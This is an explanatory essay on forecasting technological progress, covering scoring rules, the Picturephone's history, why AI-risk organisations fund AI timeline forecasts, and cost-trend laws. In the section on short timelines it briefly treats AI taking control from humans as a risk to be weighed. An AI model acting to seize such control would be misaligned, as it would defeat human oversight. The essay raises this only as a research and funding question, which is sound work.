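# Forecasting the rate of technology development: why AI-focused organisations attempt it and how such forecasts fare

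## What does a forecast of technological progress state, and how is it scored?

Technology forecasting means trying to predict which machines, materials and techniques people will invent, when they will invent them, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. This is close to the definition in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it concerns. A company planning its next product may use a horizon of only a year or two, but the main subject here is long-range forecasts, which have horizons of ten years or more.

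People have made such forecasts for over a century, but organised forecasting began at the end of the Second World War, with the American military as its first customer. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* to tell the US Army Air Forces what the war had produced and what research should follow. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began in the late 1940s as an aid to the Air Force, also took up forecasting. Its staff devised the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Herman Kahn, who later founded the Hudson Institute, developed the use of scenarios at RAND while thinking through nuclear war. When Gordon and Helmer (1964) set out to look ten to fifty years ahead for RAND in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, they found hardly any tested methods to work with. Three years later,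 Helmer (1967) wrote in *Analysis of the Future* that planners were looking further ahead and giving up "haphazard intuitive gambles" for analysis.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became interested in such forecasts much later, is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), it spent its early years mainly explaining the dangers of advanced AI to the public and to intellectuals. In 2013 it turned to technical research, took its present name and gave its mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" (MIRI, 2013).

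### Four things a forecast can be about

A technology forecast can be about whether a technology could ever be built, when somebody will first make it work, how fast its cost will fall or its performance rise, or when some large share of people or firms will have it. A phrase like "the video telephone is coming" does not distinguish between these, yet a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another, as happened with the video telephone.

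Optimists about the video telephone were right very early that it was feasible. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* traces the idea to an 1878 cartoon in the British magazine *Punch*. The science-fiction writer Hugo Gernsback included a video telephone in a 1911 story set in the year 2660. Read as a forecast, the story is right about feasibility but dates the first working device about seven hundred years too late. Bell Labs had a prototype by the late 1950s, and visitors could see it at the 1964 New York World's Fair.

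Wide use did not come as forecast. The telephone company AT&T began selling its Picturephone for homes and offices in 1970, and its officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. Chicago was a bigger market, but NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II* puts the peak there at 453, in early 1973. AT&T stopped trying to market the Picturephone nationwide that year.

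Cost was an obstacle to selling the working device to a mass market. One picture call in 1964 needed as much bandwidth as 125 voice telephones, according to Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket*, and three minutes in a public booth cost $16 to $27. The 1970 set cost $160 a month. A forecaster who followed electronics could have expected costs to fall. Baer (1978), in *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s*, estimated that the cost of processing and storing information had fallen by a factor of three about every two years for twenty years, and manufacturers expected the trend to last at least into the early 1980s. But even an accurate forecast of that rate would not have shown whether customers would want a videophone once it was cheap.

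Many observers concluded that they never would. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll argued that the Picturephone collapsed because most businesses and households had little need to see the person they were talking to, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. In January 1995 the magazine *Wired*, in a passage kept in Elon University's database of old predictions, called engineers' continuing work on videophones impressive but "misguided". *Prospects for video telephony* replied that Noll had overstated the failure, pointed to field trials in which people went on using the devices, and expected routine social calls to become the main use at home. For some years the sceptics seemed to be right. AT&T's second attempt, a colour videophone that went on sale in 1992 at $1,499, was off the market by 1995, and in a retrospective some time after 2000, *Invention & Technology* still considered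 internet video calls a niche product at best.

Video calling is now everywhere, as Digital Trends notes in its history of these failures. So AT&T overestimated adoption, and its critics underestimated it. A weaker form of Noll's argument may still hold. People had only a mild wish to see the other person, so they would not pay $160 a month for it, but they did use video once it cost almost nothing extra on a phone or laptop they already owned.

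Even where demand exists, a device can work long before it is widely used. Baer thought that telecommunications technologies typically took twenty years or more to go from commercial introduction to saturation. Electronic switching, satellite links and digital lines were all reasonably well developed by 1964. After that, their pace depended more on compatibility with the existing network, the supply of capital, depreciation policies and regulation than on the state of the engineering. An AI timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability, is usually a forecast of when something will first work. Anyone who reads it as the date when AI will transform offices and factories is making the same mistake as AT&T.

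### Where forecasts come from

The National Research Council sorts forecasting methods into four families. Trend extrapolation extends the trend in past measurements, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Expert judgement relies on the opinions of specialists, and is called expert elicitation when their dates or probabilities are collected by a set procedure. A model built from parts breaks an event into its causes or prerequisites, estimates each one and combines the estimates. Scenarios are stories about alternative futures, which planners use to prepare for more than one.

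Models of AI built from estimates of its parts are less familiar than trend lines and surveys. LessWrong's *Technological Forecasting*, a page on a discussion site with a long interest in AI risk, gives two examples. Anders Sandberg estimated dates for whole brain emulation, which means running a brain's workings as software, by analysing the technologies it would require. MIRI's web application *The Uncertain Future* used probability distributions entered by the user to calculate the chance that either a global disaster or artificial general intelligence would interrupt business as usual.

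The families overlap in practice. Every extrapolation involves some expert judgement, because someone has to judge which trend to extend and whether the forces behind it will last.

### Scoring

To score a forecast, one must first settle what would make it true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to check old long-range forecasts and found that their wording was often too vague. The 1972 forecast "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" can be checked by looking up the measured concentration. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague to score, because it is unclear whether a program that beat people at chess would count, or one that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else.

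Another of his examples from 1964 has reliable weather forecasts coming into use between 1972 and 1988. The word "reliable" is vague, and the dates are easy to misread. They match figures from Gordon and Helmer, who asked each member of a panel to spread probability over future periods, then worked out the year by which that person gave the event a 50% chance of having happened. The median answer was 1975, with a quarter of the panel giving a year before 1972 and a quarter giving one after 1988. The range therefore shows how much the experts disagreed about the even-odds date, but a reader without this explanation would probably mistake it for a period in which they were confident the event would fall.

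How well a forecaster has done also depends on how confident they were. If half of their predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a poor one if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser points out that if no probabilities were recorded, there is nothing to compare with how often the events happened.

Where forecasters do give probabilities, calibration and discrimination both matter. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% occur. Discrimination, which some writers call resolution, is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reports a series of 85 rain forecasts.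 When the forecaster put the chance of rain under 20%, it rained 7% of the time; when the forecaster put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecaster could discriminate between wetter and drier occasions but was poorly calibrated, being far too sure of rain.

Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a single number that measured both qualities and that forecasters could not game. He complained that under existing schemes a forecaster might find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. His solution, now called the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

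Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a technology will arrive by 2035. If it arrives, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 either way. One who says 0% or 100% gets the best possible score, 0, if right and the worst, 1, if wrong.

A little algebra explains why gaming does not pay. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster really believes and *q* the one that the forecaster states. The expected score is

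*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.25 if they state 50%, and 0.30 if they state 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

One forecast is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so judging a forecaster takes many. Even an excellent judge of technology could score 0.49 on a 70% forecast that failed, since three in ten such forecasts should fail. Suppose three people each forecast the same 100 technologies, of which 40 arrive on time. Of the 50 promising technologies, 35 arrive on time, and of the 50 unpromising ones, 5 do.

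| Forecaster | Probability for each of the promising 50 | Probability for each of the unpromising 50 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall rate | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Tells the halves apart, well calibrated | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Tells the halves apart, overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |

A forecaster who gives each of the hundred events a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated here, because 40 of them happened, but shows no discrimination, meaning the forecasts do not separate likelier events from less likely ones. Distinguishing the two halves of the set improves the score by lowering it 0.09, and overconfidence then raises it by about 0.03.

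Whether 0.15 is good depends on how hard the questions were, which is why scoring needs a baseline: a simple rule, such as guessing at random or extending a trend, against which to compare the forecasts. In the invented example the natural baseline is the overall rate, and the well-calibrated forecaster's error is about 38% lower. Brier made the same comparison with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (His original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice what the modern formula gives.)

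Without a baseline for comparison, easy questions make any forecaster look good. Muehlhauser points out that a prediction that world population will exceed five billion in ten years is bound to look accurate, and that a 50% forecast for each toss of a fair coin is bound to look calibrated. He also warns against ranking forecasters from different fields by their Brier scores, because there is much more data on sport and weather than on new social movements.

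Vipul Naik's *Domains of forecasting* (2014), part of a series for MIRI, describes two baselines for weather forecasts: persistence, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and climatology, which predicts the average for that date over the last few years. For a technology with a long price history, one can similarly extend the old trend and check whether an expert does better. The forecast in this case is usually a number, and the error is its distance from the real figure. An invention that has never existed has no historical average to use as a baseline, but one can still compare forecasts with random guessing if the possible answers are fixed in advance, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did in his studies of political experts. His "dart-throwing chimp", which guesses at random, is right half the time with two possible answers and a third of the time with three. Muehlhauser found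 that long-range forecasting exercises rarely framed their questions in a way that allowed this comparison.

A forecaster can earn a low score without making useful forecasts. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%, and a forecaster who gives the average every day never makes one. The National Research Council's committee declined to make accuracy the main test because it reasoned that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. It counted a forecast as successful if the decisions based on it turned out better than they would have without it.

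## Why would an organisation concerned with existential risk pay for such forecasts?

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Organisations that try to reduce such risks from AI have limited money and few staff, and the best use of both depends partly on when dangerous systems will arrive. In 2013 MIRI illustrated this with a 2009 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT. Yudkowsky found it obvious that within 10 to 100 years people would build an AI able to improve itself until it far surpassed them. Aaronson knew of no reason in principle why this couldn't happen, but thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate.

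In MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, argued that if AI has a good chance of taking over the direction of history within several decades, people should start working now to make the outcome good. If they can be fairly sure that it is thousands of years away, they should put other global problems first. He concluded that the date of AI was a question with "high value of information for our species".

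His own estimate was very wide. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Anyone who accepts the second limit gives AI at least a 30% chance of arriving within a century. That chance is enough to reject the priorities that follow from Aaronson's estimate, but a funder still wouldn't know whether to prepare for 2030 or 2090.

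The disagreement is now much narrower. *Broad Timelines*, by the research group Forethought, uses Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as its example of short timelines. He expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Its example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The two forecasts are for different events, but either date is early enough to justify working on AI now. People still disagree about what kind of work to do and how fast to do it.

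MIRI wanted more from this research than a date. In MIRI's review of its work in 2013, Muehlhauser gave his personal reasons for supporting the research. He wanted to test the institute's assumptions against the views of people who might disagree, learn things that could inform its actions, and do enough early work on open questions for other researchers to take them up. He also hoped to build relationships with researchers and explain MIRI's views. He listed the institute's most-read piece on the subject that year, *When Will AI Be Created?*, under explaining MIRI's views. *When Will AI Be Created?* was therefore partly advocacy, though it concluded that nobody could be confident of the date.

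### Decisions that depend on the date

Some projects take years to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Reaching out to high-school students makes much more sense in the 2035 and 2045 scenarios, because the students need time to become researchers or officials. So does backing a candidate for state office who may later win a more powerful one. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if automation comes by 2027.

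Funders also have to choose between spending and saving. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that supplies money and people for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. If that continued for ten years, its resources would grow to between 2.6 and 9.3 times their present size. But if AI research is automated by 2027, most of the money may still be unspent, because few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Shares in today's leading AI companies are also a better investment for a funder with short timelines, since a longer wait leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake those companies.

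Forecasts can also help an organisation decide which technology to try to get first. In 2013 MIRI's output included a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on selecting embryos for higher intelligence, and a post by Yudkowsky on whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of building an AI with humane values. Questions like these depend on the relative speed of two kinds of progress. Children selected as embryos would need more than twenty years to become researchers, so embryo selection could help make AI safe only if AI took longer than that. Muehlhauser also noted that enhanced scientists, or a breakthrough in understanding the brain, might make AI arrive sooner.

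Governments need time to prepare, and how much they have depends on both when automation arrives and how fast AI improves afterwards. Forethought expects that if automation comes late, progress after it will probably be slower too. One reason is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, both reaching automation and making further progress take longer. Officials would then have more years to get used to AI before automation and more time to react once AI began to improve quickly.

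### How much is a forecast worth?

The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves when the decision-maker learns something first. In an example with invented payoffs, a funder has to choose between research on today's AI systems (option A) and a long programme to train new researchers (option B).

| | AI comes within 20 years | AI comes later | Expected value at even odds |
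|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Option B | 4 | 8 | 6 |

If the funder thinks the two cases equally likely, each option has an expected value of 6. A funder who knew the truth would choose A in the first case and B in the second, for an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, so perfect knowledge is worth 9 − 6 = 3.

Real evidence is weaker. Suppose a study points to the right answer two times out of three, whichever answer is right. Its likelihood ratio is 2:1, because it is twice as likely to point to early AI when AI is coming early as when AI is coming late. If the study points to early AI, the funder's probability of early AI rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and option A is then worth 7⅓. If it points to late AI, option B is worth 6⅔. The two results are equally likely, so the funder's expected value is 7, and the study is worth 1.

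Now suppose the funder starts out 90% sure that AI will come within 20 years. Option A is worth 9.2 and option B 4.4. A study pointing to late AI would lower the probability only to about 82%, and A is the better choice above 50%. The funder would choose A whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.6, because it would prevent a mistake one time in ten. With these payoffs, a 2:1 study can change the choice only for someone who starts with a probability between one third and two thirds.

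Muehlhauser warned that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a single 2:1 update on a question that mattered to MIRI's strategy, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify the effort. In the example, however, higher stakes make the study more valuable only to a funder who is close to undecided. The study would still be worth nothing to the funder who was 90% sure, even if every payoff were a million times larger.

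Forecasts are also worth less to someone with a plan that works however fast AI develops. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and recommends choosing a "timeline-robust intervention", such as the halt that the campaign group PauseAI calls for. If the funder had a third option worth 7.5 in both cases, it would be the best choice at even odds, and the 2:1 study could not change that, because even a favourable result makes A worth only 7⅓. The objection is therefore sound for people who have such an option and believe in it, but a funder choosing between a training programme and immediate research still needs the dates. One respondent in the same discussion agreed that people plan too much around a single median year and suggested planning around a spread of possible dates instead, though estimating that spread also requires a forecast.

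### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Some people in AI safety argue for concentrating on short timelines even if they are not the likeliest. They argue that fewer people are preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, so each additional person makes more difference, and that AI is more likely to take control from humans when there is less time to prevent it. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right. Each timeline then deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage.

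Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out the value of the future that follows if AI doesn't take over. The good done by preventing a takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by that value. Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. An early date makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize power, while a late one gives China and other authoritarian states more influence. On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

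Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet that condition, and advises them to focus on the shorter timelines. Funders would probably do better to plan for a date closer to 2035, when more projects will be able to use large sums. These may include research by AI systems that can be hired in any number. For efforts to improve the world after AI, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, Forethought favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more, because humans are more likely to stay in control on those timelines and the work is therefore more likely to matter.

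Forethought presents this as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions, and a reader who feared authoritarian governments less would get different percentages. The method still needs forecasts to estimate how likely each scenario is. If someone thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, and that the future would be worth 1.4 times as much in it, the 2027 scenario deserves priority only if their work would reduce risk more than 2.8 times as much there.

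A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* makes a different case for focusing on the near term. They expect work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI comes soon. If this were entirely true, forecasts would lose much of their value. In the funder's example, raising option A's payoff for late AI from 2 to 8 would make it at least as good as option B in both cases, so no study could change the choice. Forethought agrees that urgent research also builds a community that can go on to other problems, but points out that some long-term work can't be delayed without losing something. How far the commenter's argument holds probably varies by project. A safety technique may stay useful for years, but a student outreach programme that starts ten years late misses the students it would have reached in that time.

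### Who commissioned the forecasts

MIRI's web application The Uncertain Future dates from 2009. MIRI (2013) thought good "strategic research" was highly valuable, meaning work on how technologies will develop and what people can usefully do about them now. It put Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of past AI predictions in this category. MIRI often did such research with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It found good strategic research hard to buy because very few people had the knowledge to do it and most of the earlier analysis had never been written up clearly.

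A paper by Yudkowsky laid the groundwork for Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which measured how fast software had improved, but MIRI still had to commission the study. MIRI then hired Vipul Naik on contract. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, Naik recalls working under Muehlhauser from January to August 2014 on forecasting and the world's distribution of computing power. He believed that MIRI would no longer have sponsored this work after Muehlhauser stepped down as director in 2015. Grace continued similar research at AI Impacts, which received some of its money through MIRI from donors who had earmarked it for her project.

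By then Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had taken an interest. Muehlhauser (2015) wrote *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* to inform its investigation of risks from advanced AI, and relied heavily on AI Impacts. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* for a broader purpose, to inform the funder's thinking about long-term investment and "hits-based giving", which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously. A funder whose grants may take decades to produce results has good reason to ask whether anyone can forecast that far ahead.

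Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later set up a Forecasting Fund. The fund paid for forecasting tools, tournaments and research, and aimed to get decision-makers to use explicit probabilities, especially on risks from AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers also forecast the results of their grants to test their judgement. The fund closed on March 30, 2026, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

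By then, people openly disagreed about whether this kind of spending had been worthwhile. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, argues that effective altruists made forecasting part of their culture even though it hasn't proved very useful. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*. The chief executive had entered the field to rigorously examine the "very intense claims" many people were making about AI's effects. The institute records what economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters each expect, so that governments can later see which group to trust.

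The institute's chief executive also reports that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American national security officials, but the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much difference it made. In one public example, forecasters in an institute tournament expected most existing AI tests to become too easy within a few years, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones.

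Epoch AI, founded in 2022, mostly collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that most information about AI would otherwise stay with a few people close to the technology. He believes that society will make better decisions on average if everyone knows more. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* gives its present mission as improving understanding of the "drivers, progress, and impact" of AI without favouring any agenda. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026, seven months after the Forecasting Fund closed. The funder is therefore still paying heavily for evidence about the rate of AI progress, whatever the reasons for the closure.

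The AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gets most of its money from one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Epoch AI. *AI 2027* (April 2025), the group's detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The group also thought that writing out a whole scenario would reveal neglected questions, and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

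In July 2026 the AI Futures Project moved from prediction to advice with *AI 2040*, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group now describes its mission as "to help make AGI [artificial general intelligence] go well", and treats forecasting and planning as two ways of doing so.

### Could publishing forecasts speed up a race?

An organisation that fears advanced AI could make matters worse by convincing people that it is near. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may spend more on AI and take less care, and the rival may respond in the same way. MIRI was aware of this problem early. *Racing to the Precipice*, one of its 2013 papers, by Armstrong and colleagues, is about teams competing to build AI first. In *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser thought that a "Sputnik moment" that convinced governments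 and the public that smarter-than-human AI was inevitable might start a race, as the launch of Sputnik in 1957 started the space race.

By 2015 Muehlhauser suspected that a turning point of this kind had already been under way as he wrote, but in his account forecasts had little to do with it. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that several uses of AI had become good enough to sell, so that small improvements were worth large sums. This attracted more investment, which produced further improvements. When Epoch AI began, a commenter on *Announcing Epoch* similarly argued that companies already had such large incentives that talk about scaling up AI was unlikely to make them invest much more. The commenter still thought that researchers should consider how their work might do harm. The argument about incentives has become stronger as AI companies' revenues have grown,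 but it applies less well to governments, which have other reasons to race.

Some of the research behind forecasts can also help developers directly. Epoch AI concedes that many of its projects may advance AI. It built FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, on commission from OpenAI, and it has studied what limits the growth of AI systems and how their performance improves with scale. It takes no position on whether faster progress would be good and will take on work that speeds AI up if the main purpose is public understanding. In 2025 one of its co-founders and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating jobs. Another co-founder had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A donor who wants AI to slow down may be paying for some work that speeds it up.

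*AI 2027* raises the worry about governments more sharply, because its plot is a race in which a Chinese company is two months behind the American leader at the critical point. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the scenario says "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read it, including the US vice president, JD Vance. An official convinced by the scenario could still decide either to negotiate with China or that the United States must go faster. *AI 2040*, which the same group published the following year, argued openly for negotiation.

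## Can the rate of progress be extrapolated from past data?

Forecasters who extrapolate technology trends mostly use unit cost, because companies and governments record it for many products. In the two most common formulas, unit cost depends on either the date or the total number of units made so far.

### Two formulas that usually agree

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that other technologies also improve exponentially, each at its own rate:

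*y* = *B* exp(−*mt*)

Here *y* is the cost of one unit after adjusting for inflation, *t* is the number of years since the record began, *B* is the initial cost and *m* is the rate of decline. The exponential function, exp, makes the cost fall by the same percentage every year. If *m* is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It leaves the date out:

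*y* = *Bx*⁻ʷ

In this formula, *x* is cumulative production (the total number of units ever made), *B* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −0.32, which is 0.80, so units become 20% cheaper. The percentage is the same whether production doubles from one thousand units or from one million. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

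In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the two formulas coincide if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production starts at *A* and grows at rate *g*, so that *x* = *A* exp(*gt*). Putting this into Wright's law gives

*y* = *B*(*A* exp(*gt*))⁻ʷ = *BA*⁻ʷ exp(−*wgt*).

Since *BA*⁻ʷ is constant, this is the generalised Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. With *w* = 0.32 and *g* = 0.30, *m* is 0.096 and the cost falls by about 9% a year. A forecaster could fit either formula to that history and get the same forecast.

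The forecasts diverge when production stops growing at its old rate. The table shows the same technology's forecast cost in ten years as a share of today's cost.

| What happens to production | Generalised Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps growing at 0.30 | 38% | 38% |
| Its growth rate doubles to 0.60 | 38% | 15% |
| Factories keep making the same number each year as now | 38% | 64% |

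A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on Wright's law, under which prices fall as cumulative production grows. If prices depended only on the passage of time, the subsidy would pay for more panels without making their price fall any faster.

Costs have historically fallen as production rose, but people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so this link doesn't show how much production lowers costs. Wartime provides a better test because armies order weapons regardless of price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used data on American military production in the Second World War and found that production experience and independent technological progress contributed roughly equally to lowering costs. If the same split holds in peacetime, forecasts based on Wright's law alone may overestimate a subsidy's effect by about a factor of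 two.

Some technologies also improve before anyone makes many of them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) cites work by Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies whose cumulative production had hardly grown. Wright's law can't explain those improvements, and they are common enough in laboratories that anyone forecasting an unreleased technology should be wary of the law.

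### Testing the formulas on old data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made the first statistically rigorous comparison of these formulas. They collected annual costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy and computer hardware, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting past data from still earlier data. For each starting year, they fitted each formula to the data before that year, forecast the cost in every later year on record and compared the forecasts with the real costs.

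The comparison included four other formulas. One was Wright's law with production lagged by a year. Goddard's formula used annual production, on the theory that large factories are cheaper to run per unit, and a formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined annual with cumulative production. Nordhaus's formula combined cumulative production with the date. It fitted past data well but gave such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues removed it. This is a typical result of overfitting, where a formula with more adjustable numbers matches both the trend and chance variations in the data.

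The remaining five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors to compare. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, while the Sinclair formula and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law did worse at long ones. But the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends less on the formula than on whether the product has a steady record, as beer and aluminium do.

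Sahal's result explains the near-tie. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of *w* clustered tightly around *m*/*g*. The hindcasts also gave Wright's law an advantage by using actual production figures for the target year. A forecaster working in 1990 would have had to predict production in 2000 before predicting that year's cost.

Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked. The paper's abstract gives the growth as 2.5% a year, but that figure is for the square root of the logarithm of the error, so it can easily make the growth in the error itself look much smaller than it is. The square root starts at about 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 a year. With logarithms to base 10, this means a typical cost forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

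Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for 51 products and worked out when Wright's law should forecast better than Moore's law. Estimating *w* precisely requires data from years when production surged and years when it stalled, to show how cost responds. Production in their data grew too smoothly for that. They consider Moore's law just as good and more convenient for forecasting business as usual, but recommend Wright's law for predicting a policy's effects, provided that experience causes costs to fall.

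### How wide should the error bars be?

A forecast of cost is much more useful with a probability attached. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. With an ordinary trend line, cost is expected to return to the line after a bad year, but in a random walk the effect of a shock persists unless later shocks happen to offset it, so shocks accumulate.

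To forecast *t* years ahead, they start from the latest cost and continue at the average rate of the past *n* yearly changes. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and the shocks are independent, the forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- *t* new shocks will occur before the target date, which adds *K*²*t* to the variance of the error.
- The average of *n* past changes is only an estimate of the true drift. Its variance is *K*²/*n*, and projecting it over *t* years multiplies that by *t*², which adds *K*²*t*²/*n*.

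The total variance is *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*n*). With *K* = 0.15 and 20 past changes, the standard deviation is 0.58 at ten years and 0.95 at twenty. These are logarithms, so they correspond to costs higher or lower than the forecast by a factor of about 1.8 at ten years and 2.6 at twenty. Estimating *K* from the same data widens the range a little more.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years. To get that many, they based each forecast on only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because the shocks are not independent and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

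Their correction lets a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The variance becomes

*K*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*n* − 1)*θ*/*n* + *θ*²)(*t* + *t*²/*n*)],

which reduces to the simpler formula when *θ* is zero. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well. In the example, it widens the factors from 1.8 to about 2.2 at ten years, and from 2.6 to about 3.6 at twenty.

The value of *θ* is the weakest part of the result. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they had observed. Averaging the values estimated from each technology's own record gives about 0.25, which would make the error bars too narrow. Still, the single value of 0.63 fit the errors at nearly all of the twenty forecast horizons. Beyond about eleven years, progress seemed slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to check.

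For solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, their method gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, down from $0.82 in 2013. It also gives a roughly 5% chance that modules will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. A plain trend line would have left out this probability, which somebody deciding whether to invest in solar power needs to know.

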